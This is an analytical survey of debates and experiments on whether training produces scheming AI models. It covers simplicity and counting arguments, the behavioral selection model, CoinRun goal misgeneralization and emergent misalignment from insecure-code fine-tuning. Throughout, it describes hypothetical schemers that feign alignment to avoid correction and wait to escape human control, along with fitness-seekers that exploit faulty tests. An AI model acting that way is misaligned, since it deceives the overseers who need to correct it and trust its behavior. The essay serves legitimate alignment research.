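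No result shows that the goals a large model learns have low path dependence. The sampling experiments come closest, but they used small networks and could not distinguish between rules that agree on ordinary test inputs.

### If the order of learning matters

For high path dependence, Hubinger asks how long the route to each kind of model is and how much each step improves performance. A model starts with proxies, which are rough goals that usually go along with success, such as moving right in the coin game. Meanwhile, it learns about the world and eventually about its own training. In 2022, Hubinger thought language models did not yet have this awareness of their situation. A later commenter on the post wrote that the prediction that they would acquire it seems to be supported by evidence that models recognize evaluations.

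Training would produce an internally aligned model only if it perfected the proxies before the model learned about its training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because improving the proxies brings diminishing returns, so he expects training to improve the proxies and the model's knowledge together.

Training would produce a corrigibly aligned model by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the model's understanding of what its developers want. Getting this pointer exactly right is difficult. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but sometimes it will follow a person. A pointer to "whatever this person says" can also pick the wrong target in some cases, and each one takes more training to correct.

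To produce a schemer, training only has to turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. The model can then work out that good behavior now will help it later, and it immediately uses everything it knows about the intended goal. From then on, its own goal has no effect on performance, so training puts little pressure on that goal to change.

Robert Kirk, in a comment on the post, doubted that extending a goal is so easy, because some proxies, such as starting to wrap up a task to present it to a person, only make sense near the end of that task. Kirk also argued that if the model already has a single concept of the training objective, pointing its goal at that concept should be as easy as making its proxies long-term. Carlsmith adds that turning the model into a reward seeker would improve performance at least as much as turning it into a schemer.

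To settle this, we would need a theory that compares how steeply the loss falls along each route in a real network. The central flows described earlier don't provide this comparison for large models, and the experiments on the order of learning covered skills, not goals, so no known result ranks Hubinger's three routes.

### If only the finished model matters

For low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity, meaning the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the weights. The comparison divides this length into three parts:

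C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(goal).

The optimization procedure is whatever the model uses to find actions that achieve its goal. All three kinds of model have to understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger assumes their world models and optimization procedures are equally complex and only their goals differ. An internally aligned model has to specify everything its developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify a reliable pointer to it. Both specifications get longer as the intended goal becomes more complex. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and the length of that specification stays the same. Past some level of complexity in the intended goal, the schemer is therefore the simplest model. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide so cleanly, but thinks conclusions from this picture will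 generalize.

The argument depends on the intended goal being complex, and the goal of pretraining may not be. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) says that the relevant measure is roughly "description complexity given a good world model". By that measure, predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goal, because nearly all the difficulty lies in modeling the world. The paper concludes that the case for deception is substantially weaker for pretraining than for a goal such as satisfying human preferences. Developers usually pursue the second kind of goal in later stages of training.

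To support this step, theory would have to supply a measure of a goal's complexity and show that training favors goals that score low on it. The sampling experiments cannot do this, because they would count a schemer and an aligned model with the same outputs as one function. Nobody has used volume or the local learning coefficient to compare two goals. *Simple versus Short* (2024) cautions against equating the bias in singular learning theory with a preference for short descriptions, and finds that in one setting the bias also favors algorithms that correct errors as they run.

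Carlsmith gives another reason not to apply results about functions to goals. A bias toward simplicity may help a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple. But there is no true goal for a model's goals to match, so this explanation for the bias gives no reason to expect it in them.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) also argues from simplicity to danger, but doesn't require the competing solutions to perform equally well. It argues that because singular learning theory can favor a simpler solution over a more accurate one, many datasets meant to teach human values may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives. A model could fail to learn the intended values in this way without any deception.

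### Whether a schemer is more complex after all

A schemer has to know what its developers want to imitate an aligned model. When an audience member suggested that this must make the schemer more complex, Hubinger replied that it needs more computation but not a longer description. The weights only have to contain its goal, such as collecting gold coins, and the knowledge and planning ability that every kind of model needs. The schemer works out what the developers want while it is running, so that conclusion is stored in its activations, the temporary signals inside the network, rather than in its weights.

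Kirk comments that if the schemer's world model contains everything needed to identify the training objective, an aligned model can use the same information. Its goal then needs only a pointer to that objective, just as the schemer's goal needs a pointer to gold coins. Hubinger does not reply to Kirk in the comments, but the talk contains the partial answer that the pointer has to distinguish the developers' real wishes from many similar but wrong targets, such as the wishes of one particular person.

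Carlsmith questions whether the other parts of the model take the same number of parameters in each kind of model. A schemer has to reason about why doing well in training serves its goal and about when to stop cooperating. This reasoning might take extra parameters as well as extra time, and Hubinger's sum does not include them. No theorem implies that the two parameter counts are equal, so checking would require finding the relevant machinery in actual models of each kind and measuring it.

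### The cost of pointing at a concept

Carlsmith distinguishes three meanings of simplicity that people making these arguments tend to conflate. One is re-writing simplicity, which Hubinger uses. It is how long the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Another is parameter simplicity, which is roughly how few of its own parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this measure because a network has limited parameters, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other work that improves performance.

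Trivial simplicity just means higher probability. If a thousand townspeople are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Someone who calls schemers simple because there are so many possible schemers is using the word in this sense. The claim then restates the argument from their number and adds no evidence about what training favors.

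Carlsmith measures simplicity in parameters and estimates how many a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

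Even this is too generous, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. The comparison should therefore count only the complexity added by making a concept the model already has into its goal. Carlsmith compares the concept of pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who understands both, pursuing it may be no more complicated than pursuing pleasure.

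Suppose the model has 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each one a unique label, so an efficient pointer needs about 50 bits on average. Suppose also that each bit takes one parameter, and that the simplest goal that would make a non-schemer perform perfectly has a pointer of average length. A schemer then saves at most about 50 parameters, which is one in 20 billion for a trillion-parameter model.

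Whether such a saving is negligible depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other useful work, saving 50 parameters will hardly ever make a difference. But if training behaves like sampling from a prior that halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to specify it, saving 50 bits makes a goal about 10^15 times as likely.

Much smaller differences would matter under such a prior. Carlsmith imagines concepts stored in a numbered list, with the intended goal at position 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming among the first 100. In binary, 12,634 takes 14 digits, and a number up to 100 takes at most 7. Ignoring the extra bits needed to mark where each number ends, a saving of 7 bits would favor the goal that leads to scheming by 128 to 1.

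Hubinger describes the problem as how many bits "underwater" developers start. Ten bits would be manageable and 10,000 far worse, but Hubinger doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Carlsmith declines to assume that probability falls in proportion to simplicity. Some of the small tanh networks described earlier had a prior about this steep, but over simple functions, not goals. Nobody has measured how the probability of a goal changes with the length of its pointer in a pretrained model. Without that rate, Carlsmith's 50 bits could have almost no effect on which goal a model learns, or could almost completely determine it.

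### The hydrogen objection

Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a model with detailed knowledge of the world. If training selects very hard for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce a model with that goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible. In most accounts of scheming, the model instead has a goal with some connection to its training, such as collecting gold things forever.

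If frequent use in training makes a concept simpler to pursue, as a defender of the argument could say, then the intended goal and the reward would also become simpler, because both are especially prominent in training. Some goal that leads to scheming might still be the simplest, but its advantage would probably be smaller.

Strong selection for simplicity also weakens the motive for scheming. A schemer cooperates with training partly so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones regardless, a model whose goal isn't the simplest has less to gain from cooperating. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger replied that the model might still cooperate in case its goal turned out to be the one the inductive biases favor. Carlsmith answers that a model able to see that its goal isn't the simplest would have no reason to think the biases favor it.

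No existing implicit-bias theory can predict before training which goal a model will learn, or even rank a few candidates. A theory that supported the simplicity argument should be able to do at least the latter.

### Speed against simplicity

Hubinger accepts that a bias toward speed, meaning little computation per answer, would make schemers less likely. A schemer has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, while an internally aligned model can pursue the intended goal directly. But Hubinger expects developers to move away from a speed bias because it hurts generalization. Hubinger's main evidence is a graph of translation models of different sizes. Test loss was worst at about the size where a model could first fit the training data almost perfectly, and larger models did better. Hubinger treats the smallest model that fits the data as the fastest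 solution, and infers that fast solutions generalize badly.

That inference is shaky because the number of parameters is only a rough proxy for speed. On Carlsmith's parameter measure, a solution is simple if it fits into few parameters, so the same graph could be evidence against simplicity instead. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's observation that current models don't fit their training data.

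A gentler pressure would reward a model for using as little computation as each input allows. Hubinger suggests that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, could have this effect. The model might then answer easy questions without scheming, but deception could still be the easiest strategy on hard questions that require long reasoning anyway.

Carlsmith compares the simplicity and speed biases with another rough calculation. If a model can take 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer spends ten of them deciding to play along, that decision uses 0.1% of its computation. The generous estimate for leaving out honesty was 0.0001% of the parameters, so the share of computation the schemer uses is a thousand times the share of parameters it saves. Checking whether the time has come to escape human control would take more computation, especially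 if developers set traps, and so would active sabotage.

The two percentages measure different resources, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store its conclusion to avoid repeating the reasoning. Storing the conclusion in the weights would make the model less simple instead of slower. Carlsmith's best guess is that the effect on speed is larger, but other influences, such as how early developers stop training, could outweigh both effects.

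To weigh these biases against each other, a theory would have to express both on one scale, for example as changes in the probability that training finds a given model. The theorems on margins and norms cannot provide such a scale because they don't address the number of steps an algorithm takes. Carlsmith still puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models trained by standard methods. He bases that estimate much more on the wide range of goals that could lead a model to scheme than on simplicity.

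## The dispute over counting arguments

Carlsmith's 25% estimate depends mostly on a counting argument. A model needs a fairly specific goal to behave well for the intended reason, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More possible goals therefore lead to scheming than to such good behavior, so training will probably find a schemer. Hubinger made the same point in his talk on deceptive alignment with the Bible analogy, in which there is essentially one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal.

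Carlsmith separates a strict version of the argument from a hazy one. The strict version is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. The hazy version is only that a model could apparently become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves "substantive weight" unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing but calls it "not especially principled".

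Both versions move from a number of models to a probability. Suppose there are N_S possible schemers with an average probability of p_S, and N_A other models that do equally well in training, with an average probability of p_A. The odds that training finds a schemer are then

(N_S / N_A) × (p_S / p_A).

Counting gives only the ratio of schemers to non-schemers, but the odds of getting a schemer also depend on how likely training is to produce each model. If there are a million schemers for every non-schemer and all models are equally likely, the odds are a million to one in favor of a schemer. If the average non-schemer is instead ten million times as likely as the average schemer, the odds are ten to one against. The counting argument therefore relies on the unstated premise that no difference in likelihood is large enough to cancel the difference in numbers.

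### The comparison with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit.

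Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has about 430 million digits. A function chosen at random from these would get more than half of the remaining problems right with a probability of roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Trained networks nevertheless generalize on this task. The argument also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, but they usually generalize better.

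Networks can represent functions that generalize poorly. Belrose and Pope cite poisoned networks, trained by Tom Goldstein and co-workers, that scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%, and its weights were close to those of the poisoned networks.

A commenter on the post objected that researchers spent years learning how to prevent overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that expecting it was a mistake. Scheming might be a similar problem that nobody yet knows how to prevent. The sampling experiments support this objection only in part. Small networks often generalized without any optimizer, but how well they did depended on settings that engineers choose.

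A more important difference between the two problems is that engineers could detect overfitting by testing networks on held-out data, and so could tell which remedies worked. A capable schemer would also do well on held-out data, so the same test would not reveal it.

### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument relies on this principle and that the principle is false. The sides of a coin or die are equally likely to land face up only because people design them that way. A falling die can pass through any orientation, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. Someone who divides the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't" could use the principle to give any event a 50% chance.

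*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random radius and draw the chord perpendicular to it through a random point on it, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk, the answer is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the question doesn't specify which method to use.

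One reader replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possible goals under almost any reasonable description of them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and responded that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train models.

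### Functions, settings and methods

A toy computer shows how much depends on what we count. The computer turns three input bits into one output bit, and its behavior depends on ten bits of memory. The first two memory bits select a method:

- 00 copies the first input bit to the output and ignores the other eight memory bits.
- 01 uses the other eight memory bits as a lookup table, with one entry for each possible input.
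- 10 always outputs 0, and 11 always outputs 1.

The intended rule is to copy the first bit. The training data gives the correct output for four of the eight inputs, two with output 0 and two with output 1. Sixteen functions fit this data, because the outputs for the other four inputs can be anything. The copying method accounts for 256 of the memory settings that fit, and the lookup table for 16. The two constant methods don't fit the data.

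| What we treat as equally likely | Probability of the intended function |
|---|---|
| The 16 functions that fit | 6% |
| The 272 memory settings that fit | 94% |
| The two methods that fit, then the settings within each | 53% |

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, Hubinger says that their parody makes the mistake in the first row. A valid count covers parameterizations or algorithms, not functions. The copying rule has the larger count in the second row because it leaves eight bits free, so a correct count predicts that networks will generalize. Hubinger sees the absence of overfitting as a reason to expect deception, because it suggests that training favors simple strategies that explain a lot of data.

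Hubinger applies this to goals by imagining that a model is read from an endless string of random bits. A model that needs n particular bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), because the rest of the string can be anything. As in the simplicity argument, schemers and aligned models differ only in the bits needed for the goal.

Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the aligned goal. A scheming goal takes 12 bits to make it long-term and 15 more to specify its content, but those 15 can have any value. Each scheming goal is 1/128 as likely as the aligned one, but there are 32,768 of them, so together they are 256 times as likely. If making a goal long-term took 24 bits instead of 12, the aligned goal would be 16 times as likely as all the scheming goals combined.

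Another commenter pointed out that many goals closely correlated with reward might also produce good behavior in training without scheming. With a thousand such goals of 20 bits each, the non-schemers in the first example would be about four times as likely as the schemers. Hubinger accepted the point and defended the simple model as a way to avoid errors in reasoning, not as proof that deception is likely.

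Belrose replied that giving shorter programs exponentially more probability is a substantial assumption and shouldn't count as indifference. Gradient descent also adjusts the weights of a network whose size and structure are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that one could restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and would be happy to count settings of a real network's weights, but said that nobody understands that space well enough to do this effectively.

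In a later comment on the post, Steven Byrnes says counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free. This is true of the toy computer's memory settings. But another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. In the coin-collecting video game, for example, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek it, even though a vast number of strange rules also fit those levels.

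An argument that counts algorithms also assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs, which Belrose doubts. In the toy computer, the first two memory bits label the algorithm, even for the one lookup table that gives the same answers as the copying rule. A network has no such label, and two researchers might describe the same weights as different algorithms.

If Belrose is right, the third row of the table has no clear equivalent for networks. The second row still has one, because a weight setting is a definite object. Researchers could in principle classify each setting by what the network would do on every possible input, including one that gives it a real opportunity to escape human control, but they have no practical way to do this for a large model.

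### Whether a network contains a goal

Belrose and Pope also attack goal realism, their name for the idea that a goal is a separate part of a model. They discuss a restriction proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, under which indifference applies only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. A goal realist could use this restriction to defend the counting argument by saying that goals cause behavior, so we may count goals but not behaviors. Belrose and Pope instead favor goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits triggered by particular situations, and that a goal is just a compact description people give of the resulting behavior.

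They give two reasons to doubt that training would produce a general planner with a replaceable goal. Such a planner would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, so specialized habits are usually more efficient. Even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it coherently.

Their example of the second point is a hospital system that generates many plans, estimates each one's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system generated more plans, it would probably choose ones that exploit errors in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Generating more plans wouldn't make it scheme to prevent lawsuits.

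Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behavior. A person may book a flight to New York because they want to go there and know that the flight will take them. If a model is that strategic, its goals are more than a convenient description. Carlsmith's argument is about such models, and he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak sense.

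The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replies that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, and they still ended up with distinct parts. That makes a separable goal possible but doesn't show that gradient descent will create one. The hospital example is similarly limited because it describes one simple search procedure, not every way a network could plan.

### Carlsmith's restaurants

Carlsmith defends the hazy version with an analogy. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give a lot of weight to Chinese food. Now suppose the city also has far more cinemas than golf courses, but we learn that Bob recently played golf. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but that is little evidence about where Bob eats.

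Carlsmith argues that, in the same way, we learn little about scheming from the fact that networks don't overfit unless we can name the property that training selects for and show that schemers lack it. If that property is simplicity, schemers may have it too.

This is a good answer to the claim that one failure discredits all counting. But the analogy makes counting look more reliable than it is. Restaurants need customers, so a thousand Chinese restaurants are evidence that people in the city like Chinese food, whereas the number of conceivable goals is not evidence about what training favors. Carlsmith also says that direct evidence about training's biases would quickly outweigh any count, and recommends looking for it.

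### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) distinguishes two influences that counting arguments tend to conflate. The first is behavioral selection, in which training strengthens whatever patterns in the network lead to rewarded actions. The second is implicit priors, which include everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others.

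Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The term describes behavior and doesn't assume that the network has a separate part for goals, which avoids much of the dispute about goal realism.

The model draws a causal graph from a pattern's actions, through reward, to its influence on the deployed AI, and picks out three kinds of motivation that selection can favor strongly:

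- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something that such influence would help them get.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, that together earn high reward.

The intended motivation scores lower if the reward is flawed, for instance if a coding model can earn more by exploiting a faulty test than by following instructions. Schemers can also score lower if they pass up reward to pursue another plan or mistake a test for a real opportunity.

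Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which the result depends on both the prior and the strength of selection. Suppose selection favors a schemer and a reward-seeker equally, each by a factor of five over the intended motivation. The prior still decides how the probability divides:

| Prior for intended motivation, reward-seeker and schemer | Probability after selection |
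|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 64%, 18%, 18% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 5%, 48%, 48% |

Mallen and Shlegeris list several considerations that could shape this prior. Simplicity may favor both schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges, because one general motivation can cover every situation with fewer parameters. Counting favors schemers over fitness-seekers, since many different long-term goals lead to scheming. Speed favors fitness-seekers, which can skip the reasoning from a distant goal to the need for reward. The intended motivation may also start with an advantage if pretraining and the developer's written instructions make it prominent. They don't put numbers on any of these, so their model includes counting in the prior without specifying how much it should matter.

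One commenter objected that a counting argument is invalid unless it is based on the network's actual prior. Another asked whether speed belongs in the prior, since a slow motivation seems to be at a disadvantage only if slowness lowers reward. The reply was that some limits on speed have nothing to do with reward. For example, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential reasoning steps it can do before producing each token.

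Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) develops the model further and adds a reason to doubt that training would favor schemers. A schemer needs some machinery that makes it seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If training never uses the part that would make it stop, that part may degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research presents this as a possibility and does not test it experimentally. It also warns that developers who train away obvious reward-seeking may end up with schemers, or with fitness-seekers that are harder to detect.

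In a later clarification, Mallen wrote that the original post should have said more about what the model omits. An AI's own reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of its motivations. Mallen also expects motivations to change during deployment as AIs gain memory and communicate with one another. A prior measured at the end of training would capture neither effect.

### Which versions need a computed prior

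The strict version of the counting argument needs a computed prior, because "probably a schemer" compares the total probability of all schemers with that of all other models training might reach. Hubinger's version also needs one. In the example with bits, changing one unmeasured number from 12 to 24 reversed the conclusion. The sampling experiments estimated a prior over functions of seven bits, but nobody has estimated one over motives.

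Confident optimism has the same requirement. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't show that the probability is small. They also argue that networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. That is relevant evidence, but turning it into a probability requires translating frequencies into motives, which Pope considers the main obstacle to using this theory.

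The hazy version needs only the weaker claim that nobody has good evidence of a bias against schemers strong enough to make them very unlikely. This can justify taking scheming seriously, but reaching a figure such as 25% requires further judgment.

An even weaker claim is that good behavior in training doesn't reveal a model's motive. This requires only that two motives could lead to the same behavior in training, so it needs no count or prior. It gives developers a reason to test for scheming but doesn't imply that they will find it.

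## Fine-tuning experiments on which behavior a model generalizes to

Researchers use counting arguments to try to predict which of several well-behaved models training will produce. For simpler behaviors, they can find out by experiment which one a model generalizes to. They train the model on data that fit two or more behaviors, then test it in situations where those behaviors differ. The result supports a theory of inductive bias only if the theory favored that behavior beforehand.

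### CoinRun

The standard example is the coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right end, and it learned to go right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

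Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels helped, as mentioned earlier, and more randomization helped even more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

Another game required more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Somewhat to their surprise, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. No theory had predicted how much variety either game would require.

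The researchers expected that any proxy (a substitute for the intended goal) an agent learned would correlate with reward during training. It would also tend to be easier to learn, either because it used features that the model's inductive biases favor or because it gave more frequent feedback. "Go right" fits this description. But they had no measure that ranked "go right" above "go to the coin" before training, and they left for future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Two of their other tests came from proposals that safety researchers had published in 2019 and 2020, so people had foreseen this kind of failure, though not by calculation.

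One maze test resembles the color-and-shape example in Hubinger's talk. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, again favoring color over shape. The paper gives no calculation that would have predicted this preference.

Even in CoinRun, the agent's exact goal is hard to identify. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and adding or removing a coin did not clearly change them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the place the critic rated highest. The actor and critic had therefore learned different rules, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

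Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition that requires a prior over goals. It tests whether pursuit of some goal explains an agent's observed moves better than a fixed set of reactions does. In a small grid where the only possible goals were squares to reach, they could calculate a probability for each explanation, and the definition correctly separated agents with the wrong goal from agents that had merely memorized a route. They concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

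### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow behavior, writing insecure code, and a broad one, being harmful in general, and to a significant extent the model learned the broad one.

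How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and co-workers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational examples contained the same kind of flaws, so the flaws alone could not have caused the effect.

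Turner, Soligo and colleagues note that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. If any theory of inductive bias implied it, those experts had not drawn that conclusion.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 coding examples and a single pass through them. For each open model, they trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then scored both on 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only two did so with both random seeds, and three more did so with one:

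| Model | Weights | Drop in alignment score, first seed | Drop in alignment score, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

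Scores run from 0 to 10, and the drop is the difference in score between the copy trained on secure code and the one trained on insecure code. A forecast for the last three models would have had to account for the random seed as well as the data and architecture.

Larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment in this experiment (r = 0.67), but size alone is a poor predictor. Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with only 0.5 billion weights by training on other narrowly harmful datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and co-workers, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

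### Other narrow data with broad effects

Since 2025 researchers have found many more cases of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists cases that come from training on bad advice in various fields, on exploiting flawed scoring in harmless tasks, and even on data that look innocuous one example at a time, such as aesthetic preferences. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning on reasoning models can also produce the effect. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from training a model to stop refusing requests in a narrow area.

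The broad behavior is not always harmful. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. They also compared most of the fine-tuned models with copies trained on the same prompts but with good answers, and these copies showed almost no misalignment. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often differed in which behaviors had changed, so a theory that predicted only the overall rate would leave out much of what the model had learned.

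Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the effect and its reversal through further training depended heavily on superficial properties of the datasets. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data could quickly restore a misaligned model, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

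### Why the broad behavior might be easier to learn

Most of these experiments train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The adapter could in principle learn to give bad answers only in the training domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and co-workers compared this narrow solution with a general one, which gives bad answers in other domains too, and found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Of the experiments discussed here, this comparison comes closest to testing whether training a language model tends to find solutions that need only small weight changes.

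The closest-to-start rule shows how such a preference could produce broad misalignment. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust the weights on two features of a frozen model. The first, general harmfulness, has strength 2 on every prompt. The second, harmfulness in medical answers, has strength 0.5 on medical prompts and is zero elsewhere. If the training examples require a total change of 1 in the output on medical prompts, the two weight changes must satisfy

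2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1.

The narrow solution is (0, 2), with length 2. Gradient descent from zero instead ends at about (0.47, 0.12), with length 0.49. On a prompt about cooking, where only the first feature is active, the output changes by 0.94, nearly as much as on the medical prompts.

As in the earlier example with surface form and grammar, the result depends on feature strengths that come from pretraining. If the medical feature had strength 4 instead of 0.5, gradient descent would end at (0.1, 0.2), and the output on the cooking prompt would change by only 0.2. A bias toward flat solutions would also favor the general solution if perturbing the weights raised its loss less than the narrow solution's.

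Soligo and co-workers made their comparison after Betley and co-workers had discovered emergent misalignment, so it explains a known result. To predict a new one, researchers would have to measure how hard the two solutions are to reach for a range of untested datasets and models, then forecast which combinations will produce broad misalignment. They would have to do this without first training both solutions, because that would reveal the outcome they were trying to predict.

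Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead fine-tuning to a solution other than the general one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced meaningfully less broad misalignment at the same or lower training loss. We would expect this if the general solution is much easier to reach, but the test covered one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule may be a weak way to steer training toward a different solution.

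The timing of the effect is harder to reconcile with the simple two-feature example, in which the broad change grows in step with the narrow one from the start. Schreiber and Goldstein saved intermediate versions of their models and identified the last version of each that showed no significant misalignment. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average.

A steady internal change could still look sudden in a model's answers. Suppose a harmful answer's logit starts 8 below a harmless one's, giving the harmful answer a probability of 0.03%. Raising its logit by 3 brings the probability to only 0.7%, but raising it by 6 brings the probability to 12%. Small increases are also hard to detect with 720 answers per model. Zhang and colleagues usually saw misalignment rise gradually as the training loss fell, though in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then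 leveled off. The late onset is therefore consistent with the explanation based on small weight changes, though that explanation didn't predict it.

The delay is useful in practice because stopping early avoided significant misalignment in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein call the problem overtraining, though not in the usual sense of memorizing repeated data, since the models saw each example only once.

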